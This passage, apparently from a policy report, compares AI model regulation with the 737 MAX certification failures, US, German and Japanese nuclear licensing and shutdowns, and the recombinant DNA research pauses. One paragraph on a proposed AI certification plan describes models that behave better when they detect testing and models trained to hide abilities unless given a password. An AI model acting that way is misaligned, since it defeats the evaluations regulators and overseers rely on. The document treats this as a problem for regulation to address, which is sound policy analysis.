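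It is debatable whether a few per cent was acceptable, but the assumptions were the worse mistake. When the Lion Air aircraft crashed, about 240 MAX aircraft were in use and the type had carried passengers for 17 months. Even if all 240 had flown from the first day, that is only 340 aircraft-years. One crash in that time is more than 25 times the rate the FAA went on to predict. Nobody can establish a rate from one crash, and the FAA could hope that pilots would do better after a warning, but the crash was a good reason to doubt that 99 out of 100 pilots would cope. Boeing had a further reason for doubt, because one of its own test pilots had reacted so slowly in a simulator that a real aircraft would have been destroyed. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or its customers about this.

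Boeing also reviewed how it had certified MCAS, and presented the results to the FAA on 17 December. It had recognised that the sensor might give false readings but had left this out of its failure analysis, which it did not redo when it changed MCAS during flight tests. It had also assumed that repeated activation of MCAS would be no worse than a single one. Boeing concluded that none of this broke any rule, and in early 2019 the FAA agreed. The committee took the crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules as proof that the rules were flawed. An AI regulator that relied on a list of tests, which would be much newer than aviation's rules, could likewise approve an unsafe system that passed every test.

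In February 2019 Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". On 10 March a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began to give false readings after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes.

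The MAX's design was unsafe whatever the airlines did, because one faulty sensor could cause even experienced pilots to lose control. Both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours. Some critics blamed the airlines, and poor maintenance and training may well have made the crashes more likely. Investigators rejected photographs that the Lion Air mechanic offered as proof of his repair, and the Ethiopian captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator.

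### The grounding

China's regulator told its airlines to stop flying the MAX soon after the second crash, and Europe's regulator followed. The FAA at first said it had no grounds to do the same, then reversed its position. The aircraft had been out of service since March 2019, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

The Chinese and European regulators knew no more about the MAX than the FAA, and possibly less, since the FAA had certified it and produced the risk estimate. But they treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months as reason enough to stop flights until somebody could explain them, while the FAA first wanted evidence of a common cause. When the committee later asked Dickson whether the FAA should have grounded the fleet after the first crash, he replied that the FAA is a "data-driven organization"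 and had not known the root cause at the time. His written answers undercut this by acknowledging that the agency had known about the faulty sensor and MCAS's role. A regulator that waits for a complete explanation will in practice let the aircraft fly, since investigations can be slow. The report on the Lion Air crash took a full year to finish.

Grounding the MAX took days, but returning it to service took much longer. It was still grounded worldwide in March 2020 (House Transportation Committee, *Nearly One Year After Launching Its Boeing 737 MAX Investigation*, 2020), and six months later regulators were preparing to certify its return (Business Traveler USA, *Congressional Report on 737 MAX Mismanagement Released*, 2020). The FAA eventually let it fly again. Boeing lost billions of dollars (Levin, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*,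 2020).

Both sides in the argument over AI can cite the length of the review. The FAA had expected a software fix within months, and a government that halts an AI model expecting a quick repair could be just as optimistic. But the length of the review also suggests how much the original certification had missed. Keeping the fleet flying until the review ended would have exposed passengers to the fault for well over a year.

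The FAA acted faster in early 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. Although nobody had died, this time the agency did not wait for a second accident and grounded aircraft of that type until inspectors had checked them.

### What delegation contributed

Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer do some of the work of certifying a new aircraft. This makes sense because the company's engineers know the design best. The FAA's certification service employs over 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts, and it would need many more to do all the work itself.

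These employees check the work of the company that pays them, which is an obvious weakness. At Boeing, the programme's lead administrator was a company vice-president. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation among the committee's five main factors, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment. The committee went further and attributed the FAA's poor oversight to "regulatory capture".

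Delegation also affected what the FAA knew. Boeing redesigned MCAS during testing but told the agency about the changes in a disjointed way. A regulator that delegates most of the engineering checks depends on the company to report changes that it might have noticed by doing the checks itself. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep quiet, because it had designed the MAX so that airlines would not have to put their existing 737 pilots through expensive simulator training. In 2021, facing a charge of fraud conspiracy over the MAX, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

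But delegation cannot explain why the MAX kept flying after the first crash, because the FAA's own staff estimated the risk and its managers left the fleet in the air. Bahrami told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, and the FAA refused to say which senior officials had known about it. The agency needed a rule requiring staff to send such findings to someone with the power to ground the fleet, and making that person answer for the decision. Hiring more inspectors would not have solved this problem.

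Congress later tightened delegation without ending it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about their designs. These changes address the conflict of interest and the concealment, but they do less to make the agency act promptly on information it already has.

### Salvador's plan for certifying AI models

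Salvador argues that developing a frontier model is similar enough to developing an airliner for the same certification process to work. In both cases, a few companies spend heavily on a design, produce something they can test, and release it for long-term use. Salvador proposes a Federal AI Administration that would certify any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. When Salvador proposed this threshold in 2024, no model was known to have reached it.

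| Phase | What happens | What the developer needs to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The developer discusses its plans with the regulator | A report of the computing power it intends to use |
| Before training | The developer submits the design, predicted capabilities, safety measures and data-centre security | Authorisation to train |
| Training | The regulator compares the model with the predictions, while both sides write the certification basis and test plan | An agreed basis and plan, and a finished model |
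| Showing and finding compliance | The developer runs the tests, and the regulator repeats some of them with full access to the model | A deployment card that states the permitted uses |
| After deployment | The developer repeats tests and reports incidents, and the regulator inspects | Continued compliance, or the regulator may suspend the certificate |

Under the plan, the developer has to estimate before training how capable the model will be at several checkpoints, with a margin of error. If the estimate is too high, the developer has to pay for security it does not need. If it is too low, the regulator may pause the training, for instance because the model has matched the best existing systems a third of the way through. The developer therefore has a reason to forecast honestly, and the regulator finds out early if nobody understands how the model is developing.

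Salvador regards five of the difficulties as "deep", meaning that approval will not work without much more research. Two of these are writing the certification basis and proving that a model meets it. Every item in the aviation code addresses a failure that engineers understand. For example, one requires that a flight attendant be able to enter the cockpit in case the pilots are incapacitated. Nobody has a comparable list of failures for AI, and some of the worst may come from combinations of factors that each look harmless. Boeing made a mistake of this kind when it treated repeated MCAS activation as no worse than a single activation, even though its industry had decades of accident reports.

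Those decades also give aviation regulators data for estimating risk. The FAA could estimate the risk of another MAX crash because it knew the size of the fleet and had a figure, though a poor one, for how pilots react. For commercial space launches, it sets a limit of 0.0001 expected casualties from several kinds of hazard. Nobody could calculate such a figure for a new AI model. Salvador suggests that a regulator might instead require developers to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. That would be workable, but it would leave much more to the regulator's judgement, and a developer could more easily dispute the decision.

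Unlike an aircraft, a model might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and a dishonest developer could arrange for it to do so. Salvador recalls that Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. Researchers have already trained models that hide their abilities unless a user enters a password. Secret tests and access to the model's internal workings would help, as would protection for whistleblowers, since an employee told regulators about Volkswagen's devices. Salvador still considers it a deep problem that a company might get one model certified and then use another, especially inside the company, where outsiders cannot see it.

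The threshold would cause problems over time because better algorithms and cheaper chips keep reducing the cost of a given level of ability. Salvador cites a forecast that training a model as capable as those at the threshold, which cost over $150 million in 2024, would cost about $1 million by 2028. If the regulator left the threshold unchanged, dangerous models could fall below it, while falling prices would bring many more developers above it. Aviation does not have this problem, because building even a decade-old airliner design is still far too expensive for a small firm.

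The plan comes closest to repeating the FAA's mistakes on staffing. Only about 5 per cent of Americans with doctorates in AI work for the government. Salvador suggests that the regulator could manage with few experts if it passed much of the work to applicants, for example by having trusted developers supply automated tests. This would again be delegation, by a new agency that would know far less about AI models than the FAA knew about aircraft. Private auditors might have less of a conflict of interest than the developer's own staff, but they would still want the developer to hire them again.

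Salvador also accepts that an agency might begin by approving only model releases and add authorisation for training later. In 2024 that was a sensible way to limit the burden on developers, but it would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

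## Nuclear power: from state monopoly to licensing, and the shutdowns after Fukushima

Drug companies and aircraft makers were selling their products long before they needed anyone's approval, but nuclear power in the United States began as a government monopoly. The government later let private companies build reactors under licence, and politicians have argued ever since about how hard a licence should be to get. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany and Japan shut down reactors that already had permission to run.

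### From government monopoly to private licences

In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made atomic energy a government monopoly. The monopoly mainly protected the secrets of the bomb, so it is a poor guide to how a government might restrict a civilian technology for safety reasons. But it gave officials several years to learn from reactors in government laboratories before companies could build their own. In 1953 the AEC also set up a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor. The panel was therefore already advising the AEC on reactor safety when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954.

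The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History* acknowledges that this was difficult, because the AEC had to protect the public without stifling a new industry. Under the Act, a company needed one permission to build a reactor and another to run it.

### The Fermi 1 dispute

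The first serious test of this arrangement began in January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, led by the president of Detroit Edison, applied for a permit to build a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, became known as Fermi 1. Mazuzan and Walker describe the case in *Controlling the Atom* (1984), a history they wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

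Fermi 1 was designed as a fast breeder, which turns ordinary uranium into plutonium and so produces at least as much fuel as it uses. It would be cooled by liquid sodium, which can burn or explode if it touches air or water. Most of the evidence about such reactors came from EBR-I, a small experimental breeder in Idaho. In a stable reactor, the chain reaction slows as the reactor heats up, but under some conditions the reaction in EBR-I sped up, which heated it further. On 29 November 1955 scientists were investigating this in a deliberately risky test when an operator misunderstood a signal and used the slower of two ways to shut the reactor down. The incident lasted two seconds and melted part of the core. A larger experimental breeder would not run until 1959, too late to serve as a prototype for Fermi 1.

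The safeguards committee reported on 6 June 1956 that it knew of no facts or calculations showing that Fermi 1 would be unsafe, but that it had "insufficient information" to assure anyone that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It also doubted that experiments would supply the information before the company wanted to start. Because the reactor had not been shown to be either safe or unsafe, the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof.

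Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was one of its more optimistic members. He expected experiments to answer the known questions about heat and melting. But he worried that a new technology always surprises its designers, often through some apparently trivial detail, and that only a prototype would reveal such surprises, because experiments were aimed at known questions. Tests of AI models have the same limit. A developer that releases a model to a small group first, or increases its abilities in small steps, has a better chance of discovering surprises while their consequences are still small.

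The AEC's staff agreed that information was missing but expected to have it in time, and the company had promised to carry out many of the experiments the committee wanted. On 1 August three commissioners voted for a permit and one, Thomas Murray, voted against. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, said the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied about safety, but that waiting might delay "a very important program". The permit allowed the company to build Fermi 1 but not to run it until the AEC was satisfied.

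A week later, the committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues that he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to further research. Brooks had written that the committee's duty was to take the most cautious view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide what chance of an accident to accept.

The AEC did itself more damage by its handling of the report. On 28 June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day, while asking the same subcommittee for more research money, Murray read out the committee's conclusions. The governor of Michigan then requested the full report, and the AEC refused. It sent a copy to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC in Congress,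 but asked the members to keep the report confidential. They sent it back. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings.

### Congress gives the committee a legal footing

Anderson wanted the AEC to publish the committee's reports, hold a public hearing on every reactor and perhaps hand regulation to a separate agency. The AEC opposed all three, and some of its reasons were good. One commissioner feared that qualified people would leave the committee if their individual views became public. The AEC's general counsel, William Mitchell, warned that compulsory hearings would be hard to abolish once the law required them, even if they proved useless.

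Vance, who had voted for the permit, came to think that secrecy was doing the AEC more harm than good. If it withheld the reports, he said, the public would have to rely on the AEC alone to judge whether reactors were safe. In December 1956 the AEC began to publish its staff's analysis before it issued a permit, which gave opponents a chance to demand a hearing. Mazuzan and Walker believe the AEC would probably have kept its old procedures if the Joint Committee had not been investigating them.

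In 1957 Congress wrote the safeguards committee into law, with up to 15 members, and required it to review every application for a power or test reactor and to publish its reports. The AEC also had to hold hearings. By November the committee was reporting under the amended Act on a test reactor in Ohio for NACA, the aviation research body (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)*, 1957).

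The committee still had no veto, but the AEC could no longer disagree with it in private. A similar reform would be politically easy for AI, because legislators who disagree about the size of the risk can still agree that the public should see what the experts found. The nuclear reform would have achieved much less, however, if the AEC had not already been able to refuse a licence.

The same law dealt with a shortage of private insurance that was holding back nuclear power. By 1956 insurers had formed pools that could offer about $60 million to $65 million of cover for each plant, although no other American industry had ever had more than $15 million. The power companies still thought this was too little for a catastrophe. Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but not load the fuel, and other companies said they would not start building.

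Philip Sporn, the president of another power company, told Congress that only experience with running reactors would show how likely a catastrophe was, but that companies would not run reactors until somebody covered the risk. AEC officials planning a study of the worst accidents admitted that on many crucial points they could do little more than make "intelligent guesses". Congress broke the deadlock with the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government covered losses beyond the private insurance. The Act let the industry go ahead but weakened a check on it, since companies would no longer bear the full cost of an accident. One congressman, Chet Holifield, had asked whether this would encourage them to build reactors in riskier places.

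### Fermi 1 in court and in operation

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo challenged the Fermi 1 permit. They had political motives as well as safety concerns, because they disliked the Eisenhower administration's preference for private power companies. The AEC confirmed the permit in 1959 after formal hearings, but an appeals court then set it aside, according to the case note *Atomic Energy Law*.

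In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit. It held that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. To grant a construction permit, the AEC needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could run safely at the site. Before the reactor could operate, the AEC would have to make a definite finding that the public had adequate protection. The Court refused to assume that the AEC would neglect this duty.

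That is legally sound, but it gives little weight to the pressure that builds in the meantime. The company had already spent $8 million by June 1956, before it had a permit. An agency that also had to promote nuclear power would find it hard to tell a company that its finished reactor could never run.

The AEC was cautious at first. In October 1962, more than six years after the permit, the committee was still considering an application to run Fermi 1 at no more than one megawatt of heat (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962)). On 5 October 1966, a loose piece of metal inside the reactor blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. Brooks had warned about just this sort of trivial detail. The accident did not harm Detroit, so the AEC could say that its safeguards had worked. But although the permit had saved some time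 at the start, the unexpected accident cost the company more than three years of operation. It was still preparing to restart the reactor in December 1969, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969).

Two-step licensing suits reactors because a reactor is harmless until it is fueled. The regulator can therefore allow construction and decide later whether the reactor may operate. AI systems can cause harm while they are still being developed, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so a permit to train one would need its own safety conditions.

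### Separating the regulator from the promoter

The AEC's officials had serious arguments against Anderson's idea of a separate regulator. Few people understood reactors, and Mitchell and the head of licensing, Harold Price, doubted that good scientists would join an agency that only regulated. Inside the AEC, the licensing staff could consult the physicists and engineers developing reactors. David Toll, the lawyer who studied the question for the Joint Committee, accepted that these arguments were stronger in 1957 than they would be once nuclear plants were selling power commercially.

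Congress did not separate the two tasks until 1974, some 18 years after Anderson raised the idea. Stein explains in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that the Energy Reorganization Act abolished the AEC and gave licensing to a new five-member Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over the development of nuclear power.

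A government that set up an AI regulator today would face the same shortage of experts, and might be tempted to put the regulator inside a department whose main job is to help the industry grow. The AEC's experience suggests that this arrangement is tolerable for a short time if outsiders can read the safety advice, but that it may last for decades.

### The complaint about delay and the 2025 order

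By the 2020s the main complaint about the NRC was that it was too slow. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 to reform it. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an existing one may continue operating. It also suggests that the NRC's hourly fees and long reviews were designed to "maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development", according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

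The industry agrees about the delays. Joe Dominguez, whose company Constellation runs more nuclear plants than any other in the country, complained at the signing that "we're answering silly questions, not the important ones". NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment* adds that nuclear plants also struggled to compete with cheap natural gas and that a dozen closed. Constellation shut one of them, a reactor at Three Mile Island, for economic reasons. Another reactor there had partly melted down in 1979, which hurt public confidence.

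In its first year under the order, the NRC issued the first construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, to TerraPower in Wyoming. It approved the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan, the first time it had let a reactor return from decommissioning, and renewed 18 operating licences. One renewal, for the Robinson plant, took less than 12 months, a record. In March 2026 the NRC completed a new set of licensing rules for all types of reactor, about 21 months before Congress's deadline.

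These are real gains in speed, though the list comes from the NRC itself and the order did not cause all of them. The NRC was already reviewing the Palisades restart when Trump signed the order, and Congress had passed a law to speed up licensing in 2024. No one can yet tell whether faster reviews are less safe, because serious reactor accidents are so rare that a year without one doesn't settle the question. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, declined to predict whether the country would reach the order's target of 400 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2050, about four times the capacity of 2024.

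A deadline for the regulator need not make approval the default. Under the 1938 Act, a drug could be approved because the regulator had not responded, but a reactor cannot get its licence until the NRC finds that it is safe enough. The pressure on reviewers is similar, however. If the evidence is thin when the 18 months run out, they must either refuse a project that the president wants or accept a weaker case than they would have liked. A deadline for reviewing AI models would work best if the law also required the regulator to reject incomplete applications.

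The order also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, by 23 November 2026 (Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*). Some of the changes loosen the protections that Congress added after the Fermi 1 dispute. In April the NRC gave itself more flexibility over compulsory hearings (NRC, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process*, 2026).

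In the autumn the NRC set time limits of 18, 12 or six months for contested hearings, depending on the case's complexity. Hearings used to wait until the staff had finished their technical review, and often took years. They will now start as soon as possible after the NRC accepts that an objection deserves a hearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Objectors will get an answer sooner, but they may have to argue their case before they can read the staff's conclusions. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC responded to some of the criticism of its draft by dropping a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers.

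On 17 November the NRC published a rule that limits the safeguards committee to the reviews required by statute and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals, or report every three years on the NRC's safety research. It would also lose its right to recommend a new regulation and get a reply within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, supports the rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

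It makes sense for a part-time committee to concentrate on new designs, where its advice mattered most in 1956. Taking away its right to raise problems that nobody has asked about is harder to justify. The NRC expects the whole change to save less than $400,000 a year.

The loss of staff is probably the larger threat to the quality of reviews. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Another new rule lets applicants reuse data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments have tested. The NRC promises to review this evidence independently, though that will be harder with fewer experienced reviewers. Critics including the Union of Concerned Scientists fear that it will not do so properly (FedScoop's *NRC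 finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*).

Political control of the NRC has tightened too. In June 2025 the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner with four years left in his term. An official sent to the NRC by Trump's government-efficiency team reportedly expected the agency to "rubberstamp" designs that the Energy Department had already approved. Stein argues that the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of the government, and that its independence from the industry matters more. But a regulator has difficulty staying independent of an industry when it answers to a government that promotes that industry, as the AEC's critics pointed out in 1956.

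### Germany's temporary halt

After Fukushima, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for a few months, although no German reactor had failed. It used the time to consult two bodies, a reactor safety commission of technical experts and an ethics commission that also included people from the churches and the social sciences.

The technical experts did not find a danger that required the reactors to close at once. The ethics commission instead considered what risks Germans should accept when they had other ways to make electricity, and it recommended giving up nuclear power. Parliament then passed a law to phase it out, and the reactors that were supposed to close for only a few months never reopened.

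Germany imposed restrictions first, with an assessment attached, and acted very quickly. But the assessment may not have influenced the result much. Germany had already adopted a phase-out law years before Fukushima, and Chancellor Merkel's government had only recently extended the reactors' lives against strong opposition. The halt made it easy to return to the earlier policy. Anyone who proposes a short halt on AI so that experts can report should expect politicians to decide partly on other grounds, and should say in advance what finding would end the halt.

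The owner of the Biblis plant sued, and the courts held that the order to close it was unlawful because officials had not given the company a hearing first. The ruling did not depend on whether nuclear power was safe, so a government with good reasons for an emergency halt can still lose in court if it skips a hearing that would have taken a few days. The Constitutional Court separately found fault with parts of the phase-out law, and the government later paid compensation to the power companies.

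### Japan's long shutdown

Before the accident, Japan had 54 reactors, which produced about 30 per cent of its electricity (*Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2023* (2023)). Reactors closed for inspection one after another, and the authorities did not let them restart. The first reactor at Takahama had closed for a routine inspection in January 2011, two months before the earthquake, and did not run again until July 2023. Reactor 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, kept running until 2012.

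Japan also replaced its regulator. An independent official inquiry had called Fukushima a "man-made disaster" and blamed the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), according to Antena 3's *Cea mai mare centrală nucleară din lume a fost repornită*. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority wrote stricter standards and reviewed each reactor against them. Japan therefore halted its reactors, created a new agency and wrote new rules before it allowed restarts. Proposals to halt frontier AI until a new federal department is running follow the same order.

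Restarts under the new system began in 2015. Ten reactors were back by August 2023. By January 2026, almost 15 years after the accident, 15 of the original 54 were back, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which TEPCO restarted that month (*Japan’s Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026)). Power companies have scrapped 21 of the 54.

The new regulator caused only part of the delay. By the summer of 2023 it had approved reactors at four plants that still did not have permission to restart, because Japanese governments also seek the consent of local politicians. The governor of Niigata agreed to the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa restart only in November 2025. Expert approval had not restored the trust that people lost in 2011. Polls showed that local people opposed the restart, but the authorities refused calls for a referendum (The Week's *15 years after Fukushima, is Japan right to restart its reactors?* (2026)).

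Some of their distrust was reasonable. In January 2026 it emerged that Chubu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant, where it wanted to restart two reactors. The regulator said in July that the company had tried to cover up evidence after the investigation began. In September the company withdrew its application, and its president and chairman resigned. Because the reactors stayed off by default, they were not running on false data while this came out. The same default also kept sound reactors idle, and nobody could be sure which reactors were sound until the reviews were over.

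A long halt can also create risks. CNA's *Japan restarts operations at world’s largest nuclear plant, 15 years after Fukushima* (2026) reports that half the staff at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor had never worked at a running plant. Alarms interrupted the reactor's return to service twice, in January and March 2026, and it began commercial operation only in April. A halt on training AI models need not cause the same loss of skill if developers' safety teams keep studying existing models.

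### What the shutdowns cost

TEPCO has spent nearly 1.2 trillion yen (about $7.4 billion) on safety improvements at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, including backup power and a reservoir for emergency cooling. That spending made the plant safer, but an idle reactor produces no electricity and still has to be maintained. Yuriy Humber, quoted by The Week, writes that maintaining a dormant plant costs tens of millions of dollars a year, while a running one can earn hundreds of millions. Nuclear power supplied only 8.5 per cent of Japan's electricity in 2023, and the country had to import more fuel to make up the difference.

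In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, the economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi try to estimate how many people died because electricity became more expensive after Japan's nuclear shutdown. Prices rose more in some regions than in others, so they could compare how much electricity use fell and cold-weather deaths rose in each. They conclude that the higher prices caused more deaths than the accident did.

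This finding suggests that a halt is not always the safe choice, but the comparison does not settle whether Japan was right. The shutdown could only reduce the chance of another accident, and nobody knows how likely one was in 2011, when the old regulator's approvals had just lost their credibility. Fewer people would also have died from the shutdown if the government had helped poor and elderly people pay for heating.

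In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha used hourly power plant records and a statistical model trained on them to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Most of the cost came from air pollution, which shortened the lives of people living near the coal plants or downwind of them. The economists conclude that the total cost was much larger than any plausible benefit from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

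Their case is stronger than the Japanese one, because German reactors had not failed and the technical experts had found no urgent danger. But the result depends on the value they place on each life and on how much coal Germany was burning. A country with plenty of wind and solar power would have lost less. The estimate is also for a permanent phase-out, so it does not show that closing the oldest reactors for a few months while experts checked them was a mistake.

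In both countries, most of the harm came from what replaced the reactors. Officials considering a halt on AI should therefore ask whether people would make do with existing models or turn to less careful developers abroad. If people turned to those developers, the halt could increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

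## Genetic engineering: research pauses that produced review bodies

The aircraft groundings and reactor shutdowns followed accidents, but in genetic engineering, scientists halted some of their own experiments in 1974 as a precaution. That halt led to a government committee and safety rules that American laboratories still use. The table compares the 1974 halt with three later ones, which public authorities imposed.

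| Halt | Who imposed it | What stopped | What ended it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 | Scientists, voluntarily | Two types of experiment | Agreement on safety measures at the Asilomar conference | 7 months |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, July 1976 | City council | The riskier recombinant DNA experiments in the city | A local law based on a report by residents | 7 months |
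| Three kinds of virus, October 2014 | White House, through funding | Federally funded work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | A new review system | 38 months |
| Dangerous pathogens, May 2025 | The president, through funding | Federally funded work that might make any pathogen more dangerous | Still in force in late November 2026 | Over 18 months so far |

### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar conference

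Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974 they could insert it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. The usual host was *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some biologists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread disease. The National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, for advice. In April 1974 he met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

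Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The letter asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One type would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have joined bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Other work could continue. The 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had led the development of the technique and were among those with the most to lose from a pause.

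The group also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write safety guidelines. Its third request was for a meeting of scientists to discuss the hazards, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, so the halt came with a plan for ending it. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the halt as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so it is safer to say that no breach came to light.

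The conference met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class with safety measures. These included physical containment, such as sealed cabinets and restricted entry, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most work could resume under these measures, but the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

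NIH had created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after the conference ended. On 23 June 1976 NIH issued guidelines with four grades of physical containment, from P1 for ordinary good practice to P4 for the highest risks. The guidelines still banned a few kinds of experiment, and a scientist who did not comply could lose NIH funding.

The guidelines took 23 months, but the halt lasted only seven because scientists accepted temporary safety measures in the meantime. A government that halted some AI work could likewise let it resume under temporary safety measures while the permanent rules were being written.

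NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as experience accumulated without any known harm. They have nevertheless been the foundation of biosafety practice for 50 years, according to NIH (2026), and other federal agencies have adopted them. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft replacement that would cover a wider range of biological hazards. NIH was still considering the draft in late November.

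### Why the scientists could stop

Only a few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and many of their leaders knew one another. Scientists also wanted to publish their results, so anyone who broke the halt would have had trouble benefiting without getting caught.

The scientists who paused their research had little money at stake. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the techniques had no practical application yet. Stanford applied for a patent in November 1974, but no company was selling anything made with recombinant DNA. By waiting, the scientists mainly lost time and perhaps the credit for a discovery.

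NIH paid for much of the research, so it could make the guidelines a condition of its grants without waiting for Congress. Those conditions did not bind private companies. Congress considered bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have covered companies but passed none, and companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

Scientists could also grade an experiment's risk before doing it, because they knew where the DNA came from and which organism would receive it. The grades were partly guesswork, but NIH could correct them as it learned more.

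### Cambridge and its board of residents

The Asilomar agreement left some people who lived near the laboratories dissatisfied. Harvard University wanted to build a facility for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. At a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

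The council also asked for a review board. Some people wanted it to include supporters and opponents of the research as well as neutral citizens. The city manager wrote that he had rejected this mix because it would tend to create antagonism (City of Cambridge, 1976). He chose eight residents from outside the field, including a structural engineer and a nun who worked as a hospital nurse. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, owned a heating-oil business. The board could ask for laboratory plans and take advice from officials and citizens.

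In December the board recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, wanted to extend the halt by 90 days but got only 30. On 7 February 1977, after an angry debate about whether the universities should pay for monitoring, the council let the research continue. The Economist's *One city's concern* put the total delay at seven months.

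The Cambridge City Council wrote the NIH guidelines into local law, so they applied in the city regardless of who funded the research. The law also included the board's conditions.

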